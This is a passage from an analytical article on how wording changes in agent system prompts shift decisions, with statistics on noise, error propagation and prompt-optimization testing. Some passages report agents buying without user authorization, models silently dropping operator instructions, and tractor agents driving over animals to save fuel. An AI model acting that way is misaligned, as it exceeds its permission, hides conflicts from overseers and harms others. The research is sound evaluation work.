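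A model's level of caution also varies from task to task. In *Act or Escalate*, Llama 3.3 70B, the model behind the 6G agent, escalated most of its predictions even when they were very likely to be right. In the shopping study, it bought automatically in 63% of the cases where the person judging had not authorized an automatic purchase. The prediction task offered escalation as one of two plain options, whereas the shopping prompt stated that the user did not want interruptions. Adding a written policy based on each person's judgments cut the rate of unauthorized purchases to 31%.

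The same edit can matter in one case and not in another because it reverses the decision only if the agent's confidence lies between the old threshold and the new one. That is why the risky word had no effect on harmless code changes, which every model was going to make anyway. By contrast, an open prompt such as "Do what you want." gives the agent no strong reason to act or to stop, so a slight difference in phrasing may change its decision. For an agent that manages systems, restarting an idle test server and wiping a live database are both far from the threshold. Restarting a slow but working service at noon is much nearer to it, so a clause about paging engineers could change the decision.

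## How one wording change spreads across scenarios and steps

A clause about paging engineers applies to every later fault too, and each restart changes the system that the agent has to manage next. Jiang and colleagues claim that small changes of wording in their 6G agent's prompts have "measurable, compounding downstream effects across deployment scenarios". "Compounding" could mean at least three things here:

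- **Repetition:** one rule changes many separate decisions.
- **Relay:** one agent's output misleads the next agent.
- **Changed state:** an early action changes the system that later decisions depend on.

When an agent repeats the same mistake, the effects only add up. If a badly worded rule makes each video service cost 2 units too much, 500 services cost 1,000 units too much, and the last mistake is no worse than the first. Mistakes can compound in the stricter sense when they are passed on or change the system's state, because one mistake can then cause another.

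### What the 6G study can show

In the 6G experiment, a wording change could not spread from one scenario to the next by changing the network's state. The network file stayed the same in every run, so placing a video stream on the stadium's edge node did not add to that node's load in the next scenario.

The researchers revised only the core specialist's prompt, and the orchestrator consults that specialist last, so the change had few later steps to affect. Bad advice about a node could reach the final configuration, but it could not affect the band, because the core specialist cannot ask for a new radio recommendation. A change to the radio specialist's prompt could spread further, since the orchestrator includes the recommended band in its question to the core specialist.

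That leaves repetition, which the study suggests but doesn't demonstrate. The new placement rules could have moved services in up to eight of the twelve scenarios, but the net gain was only half a point.

*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) gives clearer evidence, from a very different setting, that the effect of a wording change repeats across decisions. It had nine models drive tractors in a simulated harvest. When an animal blocked the route, the model could drive over it or steer around it. Driving over it used no extra fuel, while steering around it usually used 2 units. One version of the system prompt listed the driver's morality as one of three scored criteria, and the other left it out. Six models that reasoned before answering drove over 0.4% to 39% of the animals when the prompt included the morality criterion and 85% to 100% when it didn't.

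A fresh instance of the model made each decision, with no memory of earlier ones, so the criterion must have affected each encounter separately. But it had almost no effect on the two models that did not reason, which drove over at least 89% of the animals either way.

### Why one edit changes some scenarios and not others

A simple model shows how the same push can reverse one decision and leave another alone. If an agent chooses the regional site with probability p, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds L are the natural logarithm of the odds. For a choice between two tokens at temperature 1, L is just the score gap between them. An edit that adds s to the log-odds gives a new probability of

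p′ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(L + s)))

The following table uses invented numbers for illustration. The edit adds 1 to the log-odds in every scenario, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

| Log-odds before | Regional site before | Regional site after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 4.7% | 11.9% | 7 points |
| −0.5 | 37.8% | 62.2% | 24 points |
| 0 | 50.0% | 73.1% | 23 points |
| 3 | 95.3% | 98.2% | 3 points |

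At temperature 0, the edit would move the service in the 37.8% scenario and break the tie in the 50% one, but leave the other two decisions unchanged. An edit could therefore influence the agent equally in all twelve scenarios of a benchmark and still change only one or two results. The same edit would appear to have a large effect if the benchmark were full of close calls. The small gain in the 6G study fits this pattern, but nobody measured the agent's decision margins, so the edit may instead have had very little influence.

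Real edits don't affect all decisions equally. The instruction "Prefer regional placement for video" should have no effect on decisions about smart meters, and its effect on decisions about video may depend on what else is in the model's context.

### Errors passed between agents

In a chain of agents, one agent may state a bad conclusion that the next treats as a fact. Suppose the first agent passes on 80% of an error and the second passes on 50% of what it receives. The percentages multiply, so 40% of the original error remains. An agent that passes on more than 100% makes the error grow. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) models chains in roughly this way and allows for errors that persist, fade, recover or grow.

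Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, tested a more detailed version on question answering. They ran the same question with and without a planted error and measured how much each agent's input and output changed. From this they estimated how each agent handles several kinds of error, such as factual mistakes and irrelevant content. They combined the estimates along the chain to predict how strongly the final output would react. The predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured reactions, compared with 0.47 for a direct regression. How far an agent's errors spread therefore depends on how later agents respond as well as on its place in the chain.

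Errors can become harder to spot as they pass from one agent to the next. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, planted 346 false statements at the first stage of a four-agent pipeline for financial analysis. GPT-4o detected 72.0% of them at that stage but only 50.9% at the last, after other agents had turned the figures into calculations and then into prose. When Singh and Pawar checked the text at each handoff, 16.2% of the false statements remained, compared with 58.4% when they used the same checking tools only at the end.

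*From Spark to Fire* (2026) comes closest to testing a prompt edit, because it put an error into the first agent's system-level instructions. In five of the six multi-agent frameworks it tested, every agent eventually adopted the error. Some of these setups included agents assigned to review the others' work.

All of these experiments planted content errors, whereas changing "acceptable" to "prefer" alters a policy. Policy errors may be even harder to catch, because a reviewing agent can check a false figure against its source, but an unwanted placement may look sensible to both the agent and a human approver.

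### Errors over many steps

A long task gives a small error rate many chances to matter. If an agent makes an error with probability e at each step, and the errors are independent, the chance of n correct steps in a row is (1 − e)ⁿ. Suppose that a change of wording raises e from 1% to 2%:

| Steps | All correct at 1% | All correct at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 98% |
| 3 | 97% | 94% |
| 20 | 82% | 67% |
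| 50 | 61% | 36% |

The 6G agent took three rounds per decision, so this kind of accumulation would hardly affect it. An agent that takes twenty steps to handle an incident would fail noticeably more often.

Independence is a strong assumption. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that work on long tasks, calls independent errors "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". It suggests that runs tend to go either well or very badly. For example, if 2% of runs go wrong at every step and the rest are perfect, the average error rate per step is still 2%, but 98% of runs are free of errors, instead of the 67% expected if errors were independent.

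Errors caused by wording are especially likely to cluster, because an agent that misreads a rule in one situation will probably misread it again whenever the same situation comes up. An operator would then see many runs without errors and a few kinds of task that go wrong nearly every time.

Feedback can correct errors. If the agent notices and repairs half of its errors before they do harm, a 2% error rate has the effect of a 1% rate, and the chance of completing twenty steps without a harmful error returns to 82%. But the agent can repair only the errors that show up in its measurements. It can move a service off a slow site after seeing the high latency, but if it puts video on an expensive edge site, latency will be excellent and the mistake will look like a success.

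*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that models make more errors when their own earlier errors are in the text they read. Keeping only the most recent turns improved performance, while asking the model to check its own work did not fully solve the problem. Dropping old turns suits tasks in which early steps no longer matter, but an agent that manages servers may still need to know which ones it restarted an hour ago.

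An error can affect later decisions by changing the state of the managed system, even if the agent remembers nothing. In an invented example, an edge site is 70% full, each video service adds 5 percentage points, and code refuses new services at 85%. If a loosely worded rule about video lets three video services onto the site, the code will refuse the next factory camera service that needs the edge, even though the rule doesn't mention factory cameras. The rising load could also limit the damage, because after the first video service the agent may judge the edge site too busy and send the others to the regional site.

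In HarvestBench, an animal that the driver spares stays on the field and can block a later trip. A prompt that changes early choices therefore also changes how many choices the agent faces later. Models that spared most animals had 24 to 30 encounters per shift, while the others had about 5 or 6. For GPT-5.6 Terra, which spared nearly all animals, 70% of encounters were repeats. Counting each animal only once changed no model's rate by more than 5.5 percentage points, so the repeats did not distort the main result much.

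### More work for the same result

Wording can also change the steps an agent takes without changing its final result. In *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, Weinberger and Hozez (2026) gave coding agents small programming tasks with hidden tests. In one condition, the researchers added "Develop several distinct approaches to this fix, compare their trade-offs explicitly" to the request, followed by an instruction to implement the best one.

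On eight tasks held back for confirmation, this request increased the number of reasoning tokens in all six open-weight models tested, by a factor of 2.4 to 7.4. The models typically considered three or four extra approaches, worked out about three that they then discarded, and implemented one.

The extra work brought no credible gain in success. Across a larger set of runs, the agents solved 95.2% of tasks with the request and 96.5% without it. The request seemed to raise success on hard tasks by 4.8 percentage points, but this gain shrank to 0.4 points when the researchers used separate runs to decide which tasks were hard. Most of the tasks were easy, though, and hardly any depended on a choice between different designs. Comparing approaches might well help when the obvious repair is wrong.

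Other additions affected the work in different ways:

| Addition to the request | Reasoning tokens | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Compare several approaches | 2.4 to 7.4 times | Worked out solutions and discarded them |
| Think very deeply | 1.6 to 2.2 times | Wrote more, with hardly any new evidence or hypotheses |
| Be absolutely certain | 1.3 to 1.9 times | Checked settled facts again |
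| Repeat the task in other words | About the same | No material change |

Repeating the task made the request longer without adding work, so length alone does not explain the increases. In a follow-up with three models, all four rewordings of the request for several approaches raised the amount of reasoning, with increases ranging from 3.0 times for a concise version to 6.7 times for a verbose one. The direction of the effect followed the meaning of the request, but its size depended considerably on the phrasing.

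Telling the agent to work efficiently and stop once the tests passed did no harm on clearly specified tasks. On an ambiguous task, however, three of five runs with this instruction failed the hidden tests because the agent never opened the file with the full requirements. None of the five runs with the ordinary prompt failed.

These were requests to coding agents, and each added at least a sentence, so the figures are weak evidence about the effect of a single verb in a managing agent's system prompt. But they show that a large change in behaviour may not appear in a score for the final result. An operator who adds "consider several repairs before acting" might find that the agent makes the same repairs as before, but does several times as much reasoning and takes longer to fix the fault.

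### The same words in different surroundings

An instruction's effect also depends on the text and software around it. Weinberger and Hozez ran the same models in two coding-agent programs. Requests to explore the code before starting work increased reasoning by a factor of 1.1 to 2.4 in one program and 4.0 to 4.8 in the other, Claude Code. Claude Code sends the model 12 to 15 times as much fixed text before the request, but it also has different tools and calls the model at a different frequency, so the extra text may not be the cause of the larger increase.

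HarvestBench isolates the effect of the text much better. The system prompt that included the moral criterion also had a "Controls" section left over from an earlier version of the game. Its four bullet points were about driving and didn't mention animals. When Brazilek and colleagues removed the section, the share of animals that Gemini 2.5 Flash drove over fell from 38.7% to about 4%, and Claude Sonnet 5's share fell from 17.8% to about 3%.

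Repeat runs make chance an unlikely explanation. With the original prompt, Gemini's rate was 38.7%, 40.3% and 45.1% in three runs on the same day, and 39.4% six weeks later. Sonnet 5's rate was 19.0% in a repeat run.

They then tried to find the responsible sentence, using Gemini:

| Version of the prompt | Animals driven over |
|---|---|
| Original | 38.7% |
| Without the sentence about flattening things for free | 31.1% |
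| Without the whole "Controls" section | 2.8% |
| Section removed, one of its four bullets put back | 5.5% to 8.3% |
| Section removed, harmless text of the same length added | 4.8% |

No single bullet had much effect, but together they raised the rate by more than 30 percentage points, so testing them one at a time would have missed most of the increase. The filler text had almost no effect, so length did not cause the increase.

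One of the bullets was relevant to the choice. It said that the tractor flattens whatever is in its way at no cost, which applies to animals even though it does not name them. The same information also appeared elsewhere in the prompt. Brazilek and colleagues suggest that the section made the model reason like a machine operator following rules. Gemini mentioned morality in 65% of its reasoning about animals with the section in place and in 94% with the shortened prompt. They acknowledge that their runs do not establish why the bullets affect the choice only as a group.

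Rates that were already near 0% or 100% barely changed. GPT-5.6 Terra started close to 0%, so the log-odds model predicts almost no visible fall. But the log-odds model does not explain GPT-4o mini's result. A shift in log-odds as large as Gemini's would have lowered its rate from 98.8% to about 84%, but the rate stayed between 98% and 99%. GPT-4o mini had also not followed the moral criterion itself, so removing text that competed with the criterion may have made no difference.

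The prompts of agents that manage systems probably resemble the longer HarvestBench prompt, since system prompts in general mostly describe tools and procedures. A sentence about cost or caution may work well in a short test prompt but lose much of its effect among pages of operating instructions.

The position of an instruction can also affect whether models follow it, at least when another instruction contradicts it. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open-weight models contradictory instructions, such as two different naming styles for the same field, and changed only where the instructions appeared. When both instructions were in one message, the models followed the first in 72% to 95% of the replies that obeyed either. When they were in separate messages, that share was 23% to 63%.

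Placing the operator's instruction in the system prompt gave it surprisingly little priority over a conflicting instruction that came later. The Qwen 3 models followed the operator's instruction 6% to 17% of the time, and the Qwen 3.5 models followed it 12% to 42% of the time. The two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI trained to prioritize such instructions, followed it 63% and 76% of the time. By the researchers' keyword test, at most 2.9% of the replies mentioned the conflict or hedged about it, so an operator reading them would rarely learn that the model had dropped an instruction.

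Most of these instructions were single lines that directly contradicted each other. Instructions such as "prefer regional data centres" and "keep latency low" conflict only in some situations, and a model may be able to balance them. Still, a preference added at the end of a long system prompt could have less effect than one placed before the rule it competes with.

Real system prompts do contain competing rules. *Arbiter* (Mason, 2026) divided the 1,490-line system prompt of a version of Claude Code into 56 blocks and found 21 places where blocks interfered with each other. Thirteen were overlaps, such as the rule to read a file before editing it, which appeared in three places with slightly different wording. Four were direct contradictions. One part of the prompt told the agent to "ALWAYS use" a to-do list tool, and the instructions for saving code changes told it to "NEVER use" that tool.

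Calling these four contradictions is somewhat harsh, because they all come from the same clash between a general rule and task-specific instructions, and many readers would treat the narrower instruction as an exception. Mason also analysed only the text and did not test whether the agent behaved badly.

Some conflicts appear only over several steps. The prompt of Google's Gemini CLI asked for a sentence of explanation before every tool call and also for fewer than three lines of output. An agent can obey both rules when it makes one call, but probably not when it makes five. Mason found a different problem in the same program. When it shortened a long conversation, the prescribed summary had no place for preferences the user had saved, so a preference could guide the early steps of a task and be missing from the later ones.

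Duplicated rules also make a prompt harder to edit. If one section of a managing agent's prompt calls regional placement "acceptable" and a tool description says the same thing in other words, changing only "acceptable" to "prefer" leaves the agent with two versions of the policy. Which one it follows may depend on their order and the text between them.

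## Why a measured gain from a prompt edit may be noise

If an operator changes "acceptable" to "prefer", reruns the test scenarios and gets a higher score, the edit may have caused the rise. But the operator may also have been lucky with the model's sampling or the choice of scenarios, or may have tried several edits and kept the best. In the 6G study, Jiang and colleagues report that perfect matches rose from 6 to 7, a gain that could easily appear even if the edit had no effect.

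### Sources of variation in a score

| Source | What varies | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | The output for the same prompt and scenario | Run the same prompt again |
| Choice of scenarios | Which requests and system states the test includes | Add new scenarios |
| Choice of paraphrase | Which of several equivalent wordings the operator used | Test several paraphrases of each version |
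| Grading | The verdict on the same decision | Use a second grader |
| Selection | How many edits someone tried before reporting the best | Test the winner on scenarios that played no part in choosing it |

Agents that take many steps can vary a lot between runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three models on the same 500 software-repair tasks, using two agent programs and two temperatures, and ran each of the twelve configurations ten times. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration. Setting the temperature to 0 did not remove the variation. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, after which the agents pursued different solutions.

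Scores vary more on small tests because the standard deviation of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks. A standard deviation of 1.5 points over 500 tasks corresponds to 1.5 × √(500/12), or about 10 points, over twelve. That is more than the 8.3 points that one scenario in twelve is worth.

The 6G agent probably varied less than this between runs. It takes only three rounds per decision, and although each published score for the original prompt is an average of three runs, every one is exactly 0.5 or 1. If the runs had disagreed, their averages would usually have been values such as 0.67. Run-to-run variation is therefore a less likely explanation for the gain, but still possible. A scenario with an even chance of scoring 0.5 or 1 would give the same score in all three runs a quarter of the time, and an unchanged prompt also gave varying results in HarvestBench.

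*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) estimated how much several of these sources contribute to the variance of an average score. On multiple-choice questions, the choice of questions contributed about 80% and the wording of the prompt 2.7%. On 141 safety ratings, the choice of judge model contributed 43.8%. Wording contributed less than 0.5% on its own, but another 12.4% came from judge models reacting differently to the same wording.

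Messing's prompt variants all had to ask for the same thing, so the figures for wording apply only to paraphrases. The results also suggest that repeatedly running the same few scenarios is a poor use of a test budget. In the multiple-choice experiment, asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of using the same number of calls on more questions first and then on more wordings.

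The 6G study compared each configuration with the experts' answer under a fixed rule, so its results did not vary with the wording of a judge's prompt. Many evaluations use a language model as the judge instead, and *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) warns that an equally valid rewording of the judge's prompt could reverse which of two systems is rated better.

### Six perfect matches against seven

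The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for a true success rate. For an observed rate p over n scenarios, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

With n = 12, six matches give an interval of 25% to 75%, and seven give 32% to 81%. Four and five matches, the more likely counts, give 14% to 61% and 19% to 68%. The formula assumes that the scenarios are independent and randomly sampled from the requests the agent would receive. The researchers deliberately chose scenarios to cover three service types, so even these wide intervals may understate the uncertainty.

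Overlapping intervals don't settle whether the edit helped. Both prompts were tested on the same twelve scenarios, so a paired comparison is possible. It ignores scenarios with the same result under both prompts and counts how many of the others improved and how many got worse. If the edit is useless, each change is equally likely to go either way. The p-value is the probability, assuming a useless edit, of a split at least as uneven as the observed one in either direction. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05.

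If k scenarios change and all of them improve, p = 2 × (1/2)ᵏ:

| Improved | Worsened | p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.031 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.070 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.039 |

At least six scenarios must therefore change, all in the same direction, before p falls below 0.05. If one scenario gets worse, at least eight others must improve. A net gain of one always gives p = 1, whether one scenario improved and none got worse or six improved and five got worse. The improvement that Jiang and colleagues projected in January, six partial matches becoming perfect, would just have reached significance.

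A p-value of 1 does not show that the edit had no effect, since a test of twelve scenarios would miss most real effects.

We can also judge the gain by calculating how often a useless edit would look better. Suppose every scenario passes half the time under both prompts, independently of the others and of earlier runs. The two totals are then equal with probability C(24,12)/2²⁴ = 0.161, where C(24,12) is the number of ways to choose 12 items from 24. By symmetry, the new prompt scores higher in half of the remaining comparisons, so a useless edit would look better with probability (1 − 0.161)/2, or about 42% of the time.

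That assumption is too pessimistic for the 6G agent, because its repeated runs apparently agreed. But if just two of the twelve scenarios had a 50% chance of passing on each run and the rest never changed, an edit with no effect would still appear to improve the score 31% of the time. With one such scenario, the figure would be 25%.

A reliable test needs far more data. Power is the probability that a test detects an effect that really exists. To detect a true rise from p₁ = 50% to p₂ = 58.3% with 80% power and a two-sided threshold of 0.05, each prompt needs about

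n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

or 7.85 × 0.493 / 0.00694, which is about 560 trials. These have to be independent. Running twelve scenarios 47 times gives 564 results, but they show only how the agent behaves in those twelve situations.

Pairing can considerably reduce the number of scenarios needed. If the result changes in a fifth of the scenarios and the net gain is still 8.3 points, about 225 scenarios are enough. If every change is an improvement, about 92 are enough. An operator who expects a new placement rule to help some services and hurt none can therefore use a much smaller test than one who expects many changes in both directions.

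### A reminder tested on 1,080 tasks

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, tested a prompt edit on a much larger set of tasks, such as choosing an apartment for a group. In half of the tasks, the model had enough information to act. In the others, it had to ask about a missing preference or goal, or propose relaxing a constraint that no option could satisfy. One version of the prompt ended with a neutral instruction to apply the task's decision rule, and the other with a reminder that the model could ask or relax constraints when necessary.

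The p-values here come from applying the paired test to the published counts:

| Model | Improved with reminder | Worsened with reminder | Net gain | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 16 | 12 | 0.4 points | 0.57 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 47 | 37 | 0.9 points | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 11 | 0.6 points | 0.26 |

For GPT-6 Astra, 28 answers changed. The probability of getting 16 or more heads in 28 fair coin tosses is 0.286, and doubling that to cover both directions gives p = 0.57. The other 1,052 tasks, whose answers did not change, do not affect the calculation. If 20 of the 28 changes had been improvements, p would have been 0.036.

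All three models did slightly better with the reminder, but none of the gains is statistically significant. Pooling the results gives 81 improvements and 60 deteriorations (p ≈ 0.09). This is weak evidence for a small benefit, and the pooled test overstates that evidence if different models tend to change their answers on the same tasks.

A third result makes Claude's gain even less convincing. Claude answered 968 tasks correctly with the neutral ending and 978 with the reminder, but it also answered 978 correctly with neither ending. The neutral ending may have slightly lowered accuracy, or the difference may be due to chance. Li and colleagues ran each wording only once per task, so it is unknown how many of Claude's 84 changed answers would have changed if the same prompt had been run again.

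The paired test detects larger effects. When Li and colleagues let Claude choose from four ready-made answers instead of writing its own, 29 decisions improved and 106 got worse, which gives a p-value far below 0.001.

### Changes that cancel out

An edit can change an agent's decisions without improving its average score. Suppose one prompt places video correctly 80% of the time and smart meters 20% of the time, while another does the reverse. Both average 50%, but an operator who switched prompts would see very different placements.

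*Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Mitra and Mahmud, 2026) counted the answers that changed between correct and incorrect after an automatic optimizer rewrote several prompts. On 49 legal questions, GPT-4o-mini gained eight correct answers and lost nine, so a net loss of one correct answer came from 17 changes. On a privacy task, GPT-4.1 Mini gained ten correct answers and lost none (p = 0.002 on the paired test).

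Mitra and Mahmud note that answers also vary when an unchanged prompt is run again, so the new prompt did not cause all 17 changes. To separate the prompt's effect from this variation, a test has to run each prompt several times on each question. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *p1* and split the variance mathematically.

They take N system prompts and one question. Prompt n has a true success rate pₙ, and the average of these rates is p̄. Each prompt's measured score is its success rate over M responses. The expected variance of the N measured scores is

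[(N − 1)/N²] × Σ pₙ(1 − pₙ)/M + (1/N) × Σ (pₙ − p̄)²

The first term is the variance among responses, which is sampling noise and shrinks as M grows. The second term is the variance among system prompts, which reflects real differences between them and does not depend on M.

Suppose two prompts have true success rates of 60% and 80%, and each is tested with M responses. The expected variance between their measured rates is 0.1/M from sampling noise plus 0.01 from the real difference. With three responses per prompt, noise contributes 0.033, more than three times as much as the real difference. The two contributions are equal at ten responses per prompt, and at a hundred the real difference accounts for about 91% of the expected variance.

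Gao and colleagues estimated how much scores varied between 16 system prompts and how much they varied between responses to the same prompt, using 128 responses per question from a small Qwen model. On IFBench, which tests whether a model follows strict rules about its output, scores varied more between prompts. On AIME, a mathematics competition, they varied more between responses to the same prompt. Automatic prompt optimization worked on IFBench but failed on AIME.

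Adding AIME questions made real differences between prompts harder to distinguish from noise. The differences between the prompts' average scores shrank more than the noise did, because a prompt that helped with one question often hurt with another. On IFBench, the ratio of real differences to noise stayed constant as questions were added, because a prompt that suited one question tended to suit the others. Training on all 30 AIME questions produced no gain, but training on the two that best separated the prompts produced a system prompt that also helped on other reasoning tests.

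A rule such as "prefer regional data centres for eMBB streaming" probably resembles the IFBench case when applied to streaming, because it should push every streaming service the same way. A score averaged over all twelve 6G scenarios dilutes that effect by including decisions the rule does not cover. Testing the rule on many streaming requests, and checking other services separately for harm, would be more informative. The operator should choose those requests before seeing the results, because selecting only those where the new prompt did well would exaggerate its benefit.

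### Keeping the best of several edits

Operators usually try more than one wording. Under the coin-toss assumption, a single useless edit has a 42% chance of beating the original prompt on twelve scenarios. If an operator tests four such edits, the chance that at least one beats it is 72%, and the best of the four will on average appear to gain about 1.8 scenarios.

Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, give a rule of thumb for the apparent gain from the best of k useless edits:

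expected gain ≈ (σ/√n) × √(2 ln k)

Here n is the number of test questions and σ is the standard deviation, across questions, of the score difference between the edited and original prompts. The gain grows slowly with the number of attempts and shrinks only in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of questions.

The formula overstates the problem when k is small. For four edits, √(2 ln k) is 1.67, but *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) puts the correct multiplier at about 1.03. Giummarra and colleagues also ran simulations that do not rely on the formula. The table compares, in points, the simulated medians with the gains that two automatic optimizers, GEPA and SkillOpt, achieved with the model DeepSeek V4 Flash.

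| Optimizer and task | Candidates scored | Typical gain if all were useless | Gain on the questions used to choose | Gain on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, HotpotQA | 9 | 2.6 | 1.3 | −0.8 |
| SkillOpt, HotpotQA | 20 | 5.9 | 0.8 | −6.2 |
| SkillOpt, MATH-500 | 20 | 6.2 | 6.0 | 0.4 |
| GEPA, MATH-500 | 3 | 1.9 | 6.0 | 4.4 |

Only the last gain was clearly larger than chance would produce, and it was also the only one that held up on new questions. SkillOpt's six-point gain on MATH-500 is less impressive given that it scored twenty candidates. Even a large gain can disappear on new questions. With a Qwen model, SkillOpt gained 15.6 points on the HotpotQA questions used for selection but lost 3.2 points on new ones.

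The effect is usually milder than in these failures. Across 17 rewritten prompts, Mitra and Mahmud measured an average gain of 7.9 points on the questions used for tuning and 5.2 points, about two thirds as much, on new questions. The difference was much larger when the optimizer could see the test questions: accuracy was 95.3%, compared with 73.4% when it could not. The results for the revised 6G prompt call for similar caution, because its test reused the scenarios that had led to the revision.

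### Accepting every apparent gain

Some agents repeatedly edit their own system prompts, scoring each edit on a small set of problems and keeping it if the score rises. In every round, a useless edit could raise the score by chance. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) compares this to testing many hypotheses on one dataset and reporting whatever reaches significance. A larger test set reduces the noise, but the number of comparisons grows for as long as the agent runs.

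PACE replaces "keep it if the score rose" with a paired test that works like a series of bets:

1. Run the old and new prompts on the same problem. If both succeed or both fail, move on to the next problem.
2. Start with a wealth of 1. Each time only the new prompt succeeds, multiply the wealth by 1.5. Each time only the old one succeeds, multiply it by 0.5.
3. Accept the edit as soon as the wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the chosen error rate. With α = 0.05, that is 20.
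4. Reject the edit if the problems run out first.

If the edit is useless, each bet is fair or worse, so a gambler who starts with 1 has an expected wealth that never rises above 1 and at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20. This holds however often the gambler checks the total, so the test can stop early without raising its error rate. An ordinary significance test loses its guarantee if someone keeps checking it and stops at the first good result.

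PACE sets a stricter standard for accepting an edit. Eight successes in a row are enough, since 1.5⁸ is 25.6, but one failure raises the number of successes required to ten. On a twelve-scenario benchmark, PACE would have rejected even the projected improvement in the 6G study, because six successes raise the wealth only to 11.4.

ZayxShawn tested the rule on small Qwen2.5 models that solved school mathematics problems, with 40 problems for choosing edits and 120 others for checking them. In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, and removing it was the one large improvement available. The table gives averages over five runs:

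| Model size | Rule | Edits accepted per run | Share judged false | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | Keep every apparent gain | 3.4 | 42% | 57 points |
| 1.5 billion parameters | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 57 points |
| 3 billion parameters | Keep every apparent gain | 3.0 | 30% | 54 points |
| 3 billion parameters | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 74 points |

The smaller model gained the same amount under either rule. The larger model's gains had a standard deviation between runs of 30 points under the simple rule and 4 under PACE, so the 20-point gap in average gain may be due to chance. An ordinary paired test of fixed size did as well as PACE in this experiment. With a milder harmful instruction, PACE gained 14 points and the simple rule 18, because PACE also rejects some real but modest improvements.

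In a second experiment, no large improvement was available and the models ran at temperature 0.7. The simple rule accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, and 72% to 100% of them were labeled false, meaning they failed to raise accuracy on the 120 checking problems. PACE accepted fewer than one edit per run. Under the simple rule, the smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy, but the 3-billion-parameter model lost nothing even though all its accepted edits were labeled false. Many "false" edits were evidently harmless. With so few problems, an edit that produces a small real gain will also sometimes be labeled false.

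PACE's guarantee applies to each edit separately. If an agent runs independent tests on 20 useless edits, each with the full 5% chance of acceptance, the chance of accepting at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) proposes a test that divides one error budget over the whole run, giving each new edit a smaller share. Hu and Tang add that choosing the best of several candidates before testing it, or reusing the same problems across rounds, invalidates the guarantee for each edit.

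Their own experiments confirm that the measured progress in such loops is larger than the real progress. When the loop kept every apparent gain on a reused set of 16 problems, the final score on that set was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on new problems. With 256 problems, the gap was 1 to 5 points. But they did not reproduce PACE's finding that false edits make the agent worse, and none of the stricter acceptance rules they tested beat the simple one over whole runs.

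One possible reason is that luck can also keep the current prompt in place. If that prompt got a lucky score on the 16 problems, the next edit is less likely to beat it, so the loop may stop accepting changes. The simple rule is therefore a poor way to measure improvement, though it may still find a good prompt.

### Stable answers that depend on the prompt

Noise can make a useless edit look effective, but it is also a mistake to conclude from steady results that wording does not matter. In *When Stability Fails*, Riasat (2026) gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a table of gene statistics from lung-cancer samples and asked each for the 20 most promising of 127 borderline genes. Across ten runs of each prompt at temperature 0, each model gave nearly identical lists.

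Two similar prompts nevertheless produced different lists of genes. One told the model to use both the size of a gene's effect and the strength of the statistical evidence, while the other told it to rank mainly by effect size and use the evidence only to break ties. Riasat measured agreement with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of genes on both lists by the number on at least one. For two lists of 20 genes that share s genes, the index is s/(40 − s).

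| Model | Jaccard index | Genes on both lists |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.74 | 17 of 20 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.08 | 3 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.00 | 20 of 20 |

Someone who ran either prompt ten times with Gemini would have seen almost no variation and might have called the choice of genes reliable, even though switching to the other prompt would have replaced 17 of the 20 genes. More repeats could not have revealed this, because every repeat uses the same wording. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) makes the same point about grading, where repeated scoring with one prompt measures only sampling noise.

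The two prompts state different ranking criteria, so they are not paraphrases, although Riasat describes them as semantically equivalent. Gemini may therefore have been right to change its list, and Claude's perfect agreement across the prompts may mean that it ignored the new criterion. That agreement doesn't show accuracy either, since none of Claude's genes matched the statistical reference on a prompt almost identical to the first. Sorting the table by effect size and comparing each list with the result would have shown which model followed the instructions, but the study does not report that check.

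A managing agent could pass a repeat test in the same way. If it sends a video service to the edge site in all ten runs under "acceptable", the operator knows that the decision is stable under that word. Only a run with "prefer" can show whether that word would move the service. Testing whether the agent is sensitive to phrasing in general takes several paraphrases of each instruction. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* calculates that even three phrasings give only an imprecise estimate of how much phrasing matters.

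## Ways to make decisions depend less on single words

When one verb changes an agent's placement decision, the operator has three main remedies: write a fuller instruction, have code check the model's output, or let a numerical optimizer make the final choice. The model still interprets the request in all three, but what else it decides depends on the remedy.

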